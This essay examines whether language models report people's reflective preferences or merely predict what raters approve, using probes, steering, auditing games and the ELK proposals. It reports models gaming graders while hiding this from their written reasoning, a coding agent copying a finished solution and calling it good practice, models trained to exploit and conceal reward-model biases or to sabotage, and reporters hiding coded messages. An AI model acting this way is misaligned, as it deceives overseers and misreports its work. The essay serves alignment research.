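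There is still no good evidence that an AI predictor is more accurate than relatives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that AI may be more reliable overall, but concedes that research has yet to show how its accuracy compares with that of surrogates. It also describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh given the 68% average, although it fits the stroke study's results after correction for chance.

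Supporters point out that an average isn't enough for hard cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) notes that many medical decisions have no single best option, so they depend on how the particular patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Surrogates seem open to help with this. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many surrogates thought that the surrogate should have the final say, even over the patient's preferences.

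Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to fine-tuning a model on a patient's records. If the records contain good evidence of what the patient wants, people can read them directly and see more of the context. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. Approval prediction shares this second problem, because a reader could not tell that the answer wasn't specific to the patient.

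The first half of the objection is less convincing in Ana's case. Her letters never state that she would leave her job, so a reader has to combine several passages to reach that conclusion. A model could help by finding those passages for a person to check. To show that a predictor does more than describe similar people, a trial would have to report its accuracy separately for patients who want something unusual, like the five who would have refused the clot-dissolving drug.

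## Testing models by examining their internal representations

A model's answer that Ana would arrange paid care doesn't by itself show which policy produced it. Researchers can look for more evidence in the calculations behind the answer. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. If a model works out that Ana would leave her job and then answers "paid care", its activations may contain traces of both.

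A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. To build one for truth, they show the model a few thousand statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations from one layer. They then fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. If *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

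*w* · *a* + *b*.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its score measures how far a statement's activations lie along that direction. Probing doesn't change the model. Researchers usually keep probes this simple so that good performance reflects something the model has already computed rather than the probe's own computation.

### The labels a developer has

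Training a probe requires labels. Labels for what raters accept are plentiful, since every thumbs-up and every choice between two answers is one, and a reward model can generate more. Labels for reflective preferences exist mainly for ordinary questions, such as whether Ana would want to know that two of her father's medicines interact badly, and on those questions the raters' verdicts match these labels.

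A probe trained on such questions could therefore track either reflective preferences or acceptance, just as the reporter in the vault example could become a direct translator or a human simulator. It could also track something else that fits the training data, such as what most people want.

Verdicts from the few people who could be paid to reflect for a month would help test a probe. Fifty verdicts on disputed questions are far too few to fit thousands of weights, but they are enough to check a probe that has already been trained. A probe that had learned what raters accept would get nearly all of these questions wrong, because raters accept different answers to them.

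### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, tested probes on models they had deliberately trained to give unreliable answers. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

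The model's internal representations still contained the correct answers in Bob's contexts. Mallen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the correct labels reached about 0.862 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.867 on Alice's.

In practice nobody would have correct labels for the cases where a model misleads people. So in the main test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's contexts, and tried them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. For addition, hard meant larger numbers. The best method reached 0.79. To put that in proportion, they compared it with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts:

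share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The probe recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of about 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than the ones in training.

Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted what the model was about to output instead. Both kinds of probe fit the training labels, because in Alice's contexts the model's output is the correct answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on questions like those in training.

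These results are encouraging for questions of fact, but they only partly apply to Ana. Mallen and colleagues had trained the right answers into their models through Alice, so the probe could find them. A model trained on raters' verdicts may never have learned what Ana would want, and a probe would produce a score anyway. The easy questions about Ana also differ in kind from the hard ones. Adding large numbers is the same kind of task as adding small ones, but someone who knows almost nothing about Ana can predict that she would want her pension form in on time. A probe trained on questions like that could learn what anybody would want, which is close to what raters accept.

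Mallen and colleagues also point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe for preferences would therefore be worth having even if it were wrong as often as the raters, provided it was wrong about different people. A probe trained on the raters' labels is unlikely to meet even this standard.

One method looks for unusual processing instead of the right answer. It records the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the outputs for each new case are from those. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method might catch a model that reports faithfully on most questions but switches to predicting approval on the kinds where it has learned that raters reject the faithful answer. It would miss a model that predicts approval on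 every question, because nothing about Ana's case would be unusual for that model.

### Probes without labels

If labels are the problem, one solution is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, researchers give the model one version with "yes" at the end and another with "no", and train a probe *p* to minimize

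[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search by tracking any feature with two values. For example, let *h* be 1 if Ana's first letter mentions her brother and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs *h* for "yes" and 1 − *h* for "no" makes both loss terms zero for every question, whatever Ana wants. The proof doesn't show that training finds such probes, so the researchers also ran experiments.

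In one experiment, researchers asked a model whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained without labels learned to tell Banana from Shed, and did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly assigned opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

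In a third experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer about companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

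Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face the same difficulty. A capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are consistent too, so adding more consistency conditions won't single out the model's own knowledge. They also acknowledge that the probe in the second experiment might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, not anyone's opinion.

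Either explanation is a problem for reports about preferences. When Ana writes "I've pretty much decided to do the evenings myself", her stated preference is as explicit in the prompt as Alice's opinion was. An unsupervised probe could easily pick up that preference instead of what she would want on reflection. Raters' opinions don't appear in the prompt, but a model trained on thousands of their verdicts is likely to represent them.

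Unsupervised probes did somewhat better on the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues found that these probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output, and that they recovered a little over half of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions. But on all the questions together, which is how the methods were meant to be used, the share recovered fell to 16% for contrast-consistent search and 37% for a related method. Varying the question templates also reduced recovery. In one model, contrast-consistent search went from recovering 67% of the gap to none of it. Ana's letters and the questions people ask about them would vary far more than those templates did.

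### What developers have found about graders

By 2026, developers were looking for a different kind of representation in their own models, one for which labels are easier to get. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, which translates a list of activations into a short description. Unlike a probe, which can detect only what its labels cover, the autoencoder can turn up things nobody thought to look for, but it can also describe things that aren't there.

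Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a first attempt to use the tool on grading. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and decoded the activations at fifty random points in each. A Claude-based classifier then checked each description for reasoning about a grader or scoring rubric. In about 5% of the episodes, it found such reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. Anthropic calls this unverbalized grader awareness. A second classifier flagged the model as adapting its behavior to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt did mention grading.

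Anthropic doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low because fifty points are a small part of an episode. It is also an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside commentary, notes that most of the card's evaluators come from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

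Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, followed in June and went further. It analyzed only coding tasks, using a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. Anthropic grouped the training tasks by the risk that a model could exploit the AI judges that scored them. Grader awareness was concentrated in the high-risk tasks, where it rose during training. When descriptions of the model's internal representations showed this awareness, they usually mentioned only that a grader existed and less often concerned how to satisfy it. A separate monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have missed most of them.

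In one example from the card, a coding agent found the finished solution in its project's history, copied from it, and explained its choice as normal practice. The tool described the activations at that point as "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice'". A justification for paid care could likewise sound respectable but be unrelated to why the model gave that answer.

Anthropic checked the autoencoder with a simpler method, comparing activations at the end of paired short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:" and the second added that an AI judge would grade the style. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, much like a probe's weights, and doesn't require many labeled examples. Episodes that the autoencoder marked as grader-aware lay further along these directions. This supports the autoencoder's result,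 although Anthropic used the same Claude-based judgments to choose which episodes to compare.

### Steering against the grader

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the representations affect behavior, Anthropic used a technique called steering, which pushed the model's activations away from those representations while it worked. One steering direction came from a prompt about being graded, and two came from prompts about exploiting an AI judge. For comparison, Anthropic made a fourth direction from two sentences unrelated to grading, one about a train arriving and the other about a train leaving.

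When steered against its representation of the grader, the model labeled fewer minor decisions as judgment calls in its messages to users. It also made fewer remarks presenting its own conduct as virtuous and declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions. The training environment's score for such behavior fell too, and it fell most with the direction that most specifically targeted exploitation of a judge. So the representation contributed to behavior that the graders rewarded.

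The effects were mostly on presentation. Anthropic didn't quantify anything else, but its impression was that the model's solutions stayed much the same. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be an answer that stops repeating her details back to her but still recommends paid care. The experiment doesn't show whether suppressing a grader representation can change a conclusion as well as its wording.

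Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became rarer and the reward fell, but measured grader awareness dropped only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must have been triggering the same habits. A model could likewise keep giving answers that raters like without representing a rater at the time, because training has already linked those answers to that kind of question.

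### A model with planted beliefs about reward models

The system cards cover representations that arose in ordinary training, so nobody knows how many the methods missed. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one group deliberately train a flaw into a model and others, who haven't been told what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

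*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that exploited systematic biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. Four human teams investigated it. The model is closely related to approval prediction because its flaw concerned what graders like. Its developers invented the biases and trained the model on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they rate recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, or that they penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training then taught the model to hide them.

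*Diff Mining* (2026) later recovered several of these beliefs using logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word fragment before it chooses one. The method looks for the fragments whose scores changed most during fine-tuning. Those near the top included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", as well as fragments that pointed to beliefs about the Swift and Scala languages and about answers in Hindi. Several top fragments were "AI", which all 52 beliefs had in common. Logits are the model's last step before output rather than part of its deeper layers, but they can reveal things that don't appear in its finished answers.

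A model that had learned to favor paid care might be detectable in the same way, through higher scores for "salary" or "carer". But a model that had learned something true about people like Ana could also have higher scores for those words, since salaries matter to her too. A list of topics distinguishes the two policies only when the planted belief is as odd as the one about chocolate.

Auditing games are also hard to repeat, because an auditor who has learned the answer can't play again and auditors vary in skill. Anthropic has since reused the format on models it trained to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data. For reports about preferences, a developer could similarly train one model to answer from the letters and another to answer from a rule about what raters accept, then ask auditors which is which. That would at least measure how well these methods work before anyone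 relies on them.

### A proposed test on Ana's question

The steering experiment suggests a test for reports about preferences. The test is only a proposal, and the figures below are invented. A developer would use the labels they can get to look for the direction that predicts what raters accept, suppress it, and ask the model about Ana again.

If the developer trains a probe on ordinary ratings, the direction it finds will mix rater approval with what people would want on reflection, because most accepted answers will also be the ones people would reach on reflection. Suppressing that direction could erase what the model has worked out about Ana. It would be better to keep Ana and the claim the same and change the raters. Suppose a panel of people who have all nursed a parent accepts "Ana would leave" and a panel of pension advisers rejects it. The developer tells the model which panel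 will score the answer, records the activations, and repeats this for many people and claims. Subtracting the average activations for rejected claims from the average for accepted ones gives a direction *d*. What Ana would want cancels out, because she appears equally on both sides. Each panel should accept about half the claims, or *d* will mostly reflect which panel is scoring.

The developer can check *d* by seeing whether it predicts the verdicts of new panels, including on disputed questions. The next step is to replace the activations *a* with

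*a′* = *a* − [(*a* − *m*) · *d*] *d*,

where *m* is the average of the activations and *d* has length 1. This fixes the activations at their average position along *d* and leaves every other direction alone.

Suppose the model answers "paid care" 80 times out of 100 before the suppression and 30 times after it. Before the developer draws a conclusion, three checks should hold. Suppressing unrelated directions should leave the count near 80, the model should still answer ordinary questions correctly, and it should get worse at predicting what raters accept, which would confirm that the suppression worked. These checks matter because steering can damage a model. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being evaluated in Claude Opus 4.8, output quality fell somewhat for every such direction it tried and sharply for one. A random direction did so much damage that the company left it out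 of the comparison.

| Answer about Ana after suppression | Other checks | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Ordinary answers hold, rater predictions get worse | The representation of acceptance helped to produce "paid care" |
| Changes | Ordinary answers get worse too | General damage to the model |
| Stays the same | Rater predictions get worse | The model misread the letters, or gives "paid care" out of habit |
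| Stays the same | Rater predictions hold | The suppression failed |

The first row would be good evidence that the model had been predicting approval, but it would not show that the new answer was a faithful report. Once it stops predicting approval, the model might rely on what Ana says she wants, or on what women of fifty-one usually do, and "she would leave" could come from a cliché about devoted daughters. To check this, the developer could rewrite the letters so that Ana dreads nursing and loves surveying. If this changes the altered model's answer but not the original model's, there is some reason to think the altered model's answers depend on Ana.

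The third row is the easiest to misread as a clean result. The model no longer represents its raters and still gives the same answer, but it may be repeating an answer that training rewarded highly. Anthropic's tests with rewritten prompts suggest this can happen. It would still be the raters' answer, and researchers would need to look for its source in the training data.

The test is weakest when Ana rates the answer herself. With no panels to swap, a developer could only vary her circumstances, for example by describing her as tired and frightened in one prompt and rested in the next. The resulting direction might capture only her mood. Since both policies simulate Ana here, suppressing the direction could also distort a faithful report.

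## Changing training so that predicting the rater pays less

A developer could test a finished model for signs that it predicts its raters, but it would be better not to train such a model. One approach is to have training penalize the kind of calculation that predicting a rater involves. Another is to change who gives the feedback, or when, so that a model that predicts the feedback gives answers closer to what the person would want on reflection.

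Christiano and colleagues spent much of their report on the first approach. The human simulator and the direct translator can give the same answers in training, so they looked for a difference in how the two arrive at them. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues, which covers methods that depend only on behavior, is another reason to look there. The developer trains the reporter to minimize

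total loss = loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures some feature of the reporter's calculations and λ sets how much it counts. If both reporters match every label, the one with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is. For preferences that isn't enough. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, predicting the raters earned 70 more points than reporting faithfully, and a penalty would have to outweigh that lead.

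### Complexity and computing time

The human simulator needs a description of everything people believe about how the world works. The direct translator needs only a description of where the predictor stores each human concept, so a penalty on complexity might favor it. This advantage disappears if the predictor is big enough. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, but they recognize objects that drift or flicker. The predictor tracks every cell. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells in each object, so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator's length grows more slowly because it stores only how objects behave.

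In Ana's case, the penalty probably favors the wrong policy from the start, because a rule of thumb is enough to predict her raters, while faithfully reporting what she would want on reflection requires a detailed model of her.

Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's whole network of beliefs to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. But if the training questions need only easy reasoning, the simulator's computing time stays fixed, and looking things up in a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take longer. They left open whether choosing the training questions carefully could make the lookup reliably faster.

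The model has had no need to compute a conclusion that Ana never reaches, so it has no finished result to look up. The faithful reporter must simulate weeks of her thought, while the approval predictor only has to simulate a rater skimming for a minute or two. A penalty on computing time therefore favors the approval predictor.

### Where the reporter gets its information

A developer could also penalize reporters that rely on downstream variables, Christiano and colleagues' term for results that come late in the predictor's calculations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen that later rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the rip will show on camera.

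In their counterexample, a careful robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the owner will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early will answer "safe" at that point.

Ana's raters resemble that owner. What they will accept depends mostly on the first few lines of the question, which describe a 51-year-old surveyor with a salary and a father who needs care. But what Ana would want on reflection depends on page 31 and on thinking she hasn't done.

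Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in any other. The simulator needs only the footage, so it works with every predictor that represents footage in the same way. But a simulator could escape the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with many atoms and few laws might be.

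A language model that predicts raters might escape without any such trick, because it relies on an internal representation of raters that may be as specific to that model as its representation of Ana.

### Comparing answers across cases

A developer can also check whether a reporter's answers to different questions are consistent. A reporter that gives opposite answers about two nearly identical robberies, for example, is probably a simulator. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a simulator could always learn to pass the checks people apply, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". Some check might still make cheating take more computation than answering honestly.

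This idea carries over to preferences better than the other penalties do, because nobody needs to know the right answer. A developer could rearrange Ana's letters so that the remark on page 31 comes on page 1. Her reflective preference would stay the same, but a hurried rater's verdict might change, so a model whose answer changes may be predicting the rater. The check would miss a model that recommends paid care to everyone in Ana's position, since reordering the letters wouldn't change its answer.

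One entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing a predictor when its answer changes a lot but its internal state changes only slightly. The center objected that a small change in the state can represent a large change in the world, such as when someone adds the word "not" to a sentence. For example, Ana writes that she would not trade the months she spent nursing her mother. If she had left out the "not", a faithful report should change completely.

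Other entrants wanted to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the translator's answer depends on what has happened to the diamond.

A simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. It works out which situations a person would think possible after watching the footage and how likely each would seem, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary for reasons unrelated to where the diamond is.

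Suppose raters think that a woman in Ana's position has a 60% chance of preferring paid care, 30% of preferring shorter hours and 10% of wanting to leave. A model could give the three answers in those proportions, using some irrelevant detail of its activations to pick which one each woman gets. Women with similar letters would get different reports, which would make the reports look personal. In the vault example, someone could eventually discover this by checking the pedestal. For preferences, an honest model would also give varied answers, because people do reach different conclusions, so the variation would not show that a model was predicting raters.

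### Making the answers useful to another system

Another group of entries rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. In a stricter design, the predictor can learn what is happening only by questioning the reporter. A reporter that only repeated what people would believe would then make the predictions worse.

But the reporter could help by sending coded messages, using its choice of wording or arbitrary answers to questions on which people are unsure. Some entrants limited the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. The center replied that a reporter might still hide a code in unconstrained details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It considered this a substantive extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of this objection.

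For Ana, the scheme needs a task whose result someone can observe, such as predicting her next letter. Reports about her mood and plans would help predict the letter. A report about what she would conclude after a hypothetical month of thought would help much less. Since nobody can check that report, it would also be a good place to hide a code.

Entries that try to keep the reporter from modeling people fail because, as explained earlier, the reporter also has to model a person to report faithfully on Ana.

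A proposal that fails in one imagined case might still improve an actual model. But the objection to penalizing complexity or computing time is more serious in Ana's case, because there the penalty seems to favor approval prediction in ordinary cases as well as the worst one.

### Making honest answers pay for themselves

Christiano's scheme from earlier in 2021 assumes, using made-up figures, that honest answering takes 10,000 bits to specify and predicting people's answers takes 1,000. He gives the model two outputs, one for each policy. Training first settles both outputs and about half of the model's picture of the world, excluding how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest, requiring the two outputs to agree on the training questions.

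The condition is valuable because the honest output already contains the meanings of words, so requiring people's answers to match it supplies most of the information the model needs about how people talk. If only one in 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ random ways of filling in the picture would have people using words correctly, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is then 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits, the same as for predicting people's answers alone.

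To break the tie, Christiano adds a more thorough labeling process. In the simple process, a person just answers the question. In the thorough one, people gather more evidence, ask several witnesses and use AI assistance. The two outputs need to agree only on questions the simple process gets right. The main output must also match the thorough process on questions where that process has revealed mistakes in the simple one. Christiano assumes that predicting the thorough process takes 2,000 bits.

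| Main output | Other output | Bits beyond the picture of the world | Fits all the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Predicts cheap process | 1,000 | Yes |
| Honest answer | Predicts costly process | 2,000 | Yes |
| Predicts costly process | Predicts costly process | 2,000 | Yes |
| Predicts costly process | Predicts cheap process | At least 2,000, less any saving from agreement | Yes |
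| Predicts cheap process | Any | Any | No |

On these figures the honest model wins narrowly, if requiring the costly and cheap predictions to agree saves less than 1,000 bits.

The follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, shows that other models can exploit the condition too. A simulator could replace the agreement test with a different condition, such as requiring the model's picture of the world to predict one part of each training example from another, and this might save it more than the honest model saves. The post then considers requiring agreement on every possible input instead of only the training examples. But people are wrong about many inputs, so the model needs a test for which questions people should be able to understand. It can satisfy the condition by modeling people as understanding nothing, so that the condition never applies.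 The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to the revised version. In a related problem, the model represents people as never bringing about situations that would be complicated to describe, such as living for a million years.

The post suggests requiring the model's two outputs to agree only on basic facts, defined without reference to what people understand. That would exclude Ana's question. If a developer included it anyway, the model could make the outputs agree by assuming that people's considered preferences never surprise a rater, which is true of nearly everyone on ordinary questions.

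A reader commented that people can be much surer how many chairs are in a room than how someone should design a chair. The reader argued that physical law constrains facts so tightly that a model can generalize from limited data, and doubted that anything similar holds for preferences. Christiano replied that people could debate the open questions and use the model's honest answers to settle the closed ones along the way. The reader answered that a model trained to judge such debates might learn to predict human judgments. In Ana's case, a debate could establish what she wrote about her savings, but a judge would still have to decide how much it would matter to her after long thought.

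### Penalizing only clear mistakes

Christiano's scheme also depends on not penalizing honest answers by mistake. To avoid this, he proposed a loss close to the approval-based one described earlier, which penalizes only answers that are clearly worse. Christiano and colleagues add an AI critic that points out how the rater might be wrong. If the rater becomes unsure, the example doesn't count. They also suggest identifying the few examples that push the model toward simulating people and relabeling them more carefully.

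Suppose the critic shows page 31 to a rater who is about to reject "Ana would leave". The rater hesitates and doesn't mark down either answer. This is an improvement, because the model no longer earns extra reward on that question by predicting approval. But it doesn't earn extra reward for the faithful report either, so it keeps whatever tendency it had.

The model is still predicting its raters' judgments, specifically which claims they will feel certain are wrong. This favors vague claims such as "She would want what is best for everyone," which is hard to reject outright but gives Ana no information. An able critic could also raise doubts about almost any claim about what a person would want on reflection, leaving few of the disputed questions to train on.

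### Ratings after the consequences

Raters who wait for the outcome can judge how well a chatbot's advice worked. In shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, customers made better choices with a chatbot trained on such judgments. That chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating what a television could do. The researchers report gains on three simulated consulting tasks and with real people, and some evidence that training on one task improved behavior on others.

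In Ana's case, a model trained on delayed ratings learns to predict how she will rate the report next year, when she has read it and may have acted on it. Suppose a hundred women in her position each rate a report after a year, and seventy of them would have left their jobs if they had thought it through undisturbed. These figures are invented.

| Report | Women who follow it | Followers who later accept it | Others who later accept it | Total accepting |
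|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You would leave" | 60 | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| "You would arrange paid care" | 90 | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The second report gets more approval even though it is wrong about at least seventy of the women. It is easier to follow, and most of those who follow it settle into the arrangement and come to think it was what they wanted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyzes this problem with a formal model of decision-making in which the system's actions can change a person's preferences. Methods that assume fixed preferences can end up rewarding a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Choosing how far ahead the system optimizes may partly reduce this. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. For example, if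 Ana's preferences next year decide the score, the model gains by shaping them, but if only her preferences before the conversation count, it might avoid telling her anything that could change her mind.

The shopping experiments couldn't detect this kind of influence, because the researchers had fixed what each customer required.

A developer could reduce the model's influence on Ana by keeping its answer from her and asking her a year later what she now thinks she would want. Training would then not reward the model for persuading her. But the model would still learn to predict what Ana says after a hard year under pressure from her employer, and she may not have thought the question over in conditions she would trust. Hiding the answer also does not shorten the wait for her rating.

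Simulated outcomes are quicker to get, but they bring back the model judge. A language model would have to simulate Ana's next year, and the model in training would learn to predict that simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may miss consequences that unfold over many stages, and they suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops. Ana's year would include her father's illness, her brother's opinions and several decisions that depend on earlier ones.

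### Raters with more information and time

If raters have an afternoon to read the letters and someone to discuss them with, training rewards the model for predicting careful judgments instead of hurried ones. How much this helps depends on why the hurried judgments were wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of raters accept "Ana would leave" after two minutes, 45% after reading everything, and 60% after discussing it. Those who changed their minds had missed something in the letters. Now suppose members of another group accept the claim 10% of the time at every stage, because they think nobody should give up a salary at fifty-one. A model trained on their verdicts would also learn that conviction, even if they had read and discussed everything.

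Several contest entrants proposed training on a sequence of better and better overseers, hoping the model would continue the trend until its answers were true. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to imitate an overseer only a little better than the last one in training, who could still be fooled. A developer can label each example with the quality of its overseer, so that the model has to learn how answers change with quality, but the center worried about what the model would do with a quality level that never occurred in training.

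Harris and colleagues tested a version of this in their addition experiment. It had some success at a quality level the model had never seen, but in some training runs the model didn't learn to use the descriptions.

For Ana, the labels might run from "two minutes" to "read everything and discussed it", and the developer would then ask for the verdict of someone with unlimited time. A model could extrapolate the first group's trend and answer that she would leave. It could not extrapolate that the second group's conviction would fade, because nothing in the data shows it weakening. It would also be predicting the verdict of an ideal reader of Ana's letters, but Ana, after thinking it over, might know things about her father that she never wrote down.

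### Leaving preference reports out of training

A developer could choose not to score answers about what people would want on reflection. The model would then fall back on habits it learned on other tasks, including any habit of giving advice that raters like.

Leaving these questions out completely is also hard, because few people ask "What would I want on reflection?" in those words. Ana's late-night message about her father raises the question indirectly, and a thumbs-down on the reply rates an answer to it. The developer would have to find such conversations among ordinary chats and remove their ratings.

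The model could still help with narrower questions that someone can check, such as where Ana mentions her savings or whether she ever describes nursing as a burden. A model trained only on these questions would be scored on finding passages, and Ana would weigh them herself. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' plan to get reliable answers to plain questions and let people work out later what they want. The model could still mislead Ana by selecting passages unfairly, though a rater with all the letters could catch that, given enough time.

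If developers leave the questions out of training, they could also use the few verdicts that raters reach after a month's thought to check how often the model's reports about preferences are right, because the model will have had no chance to learn those raters' habits.
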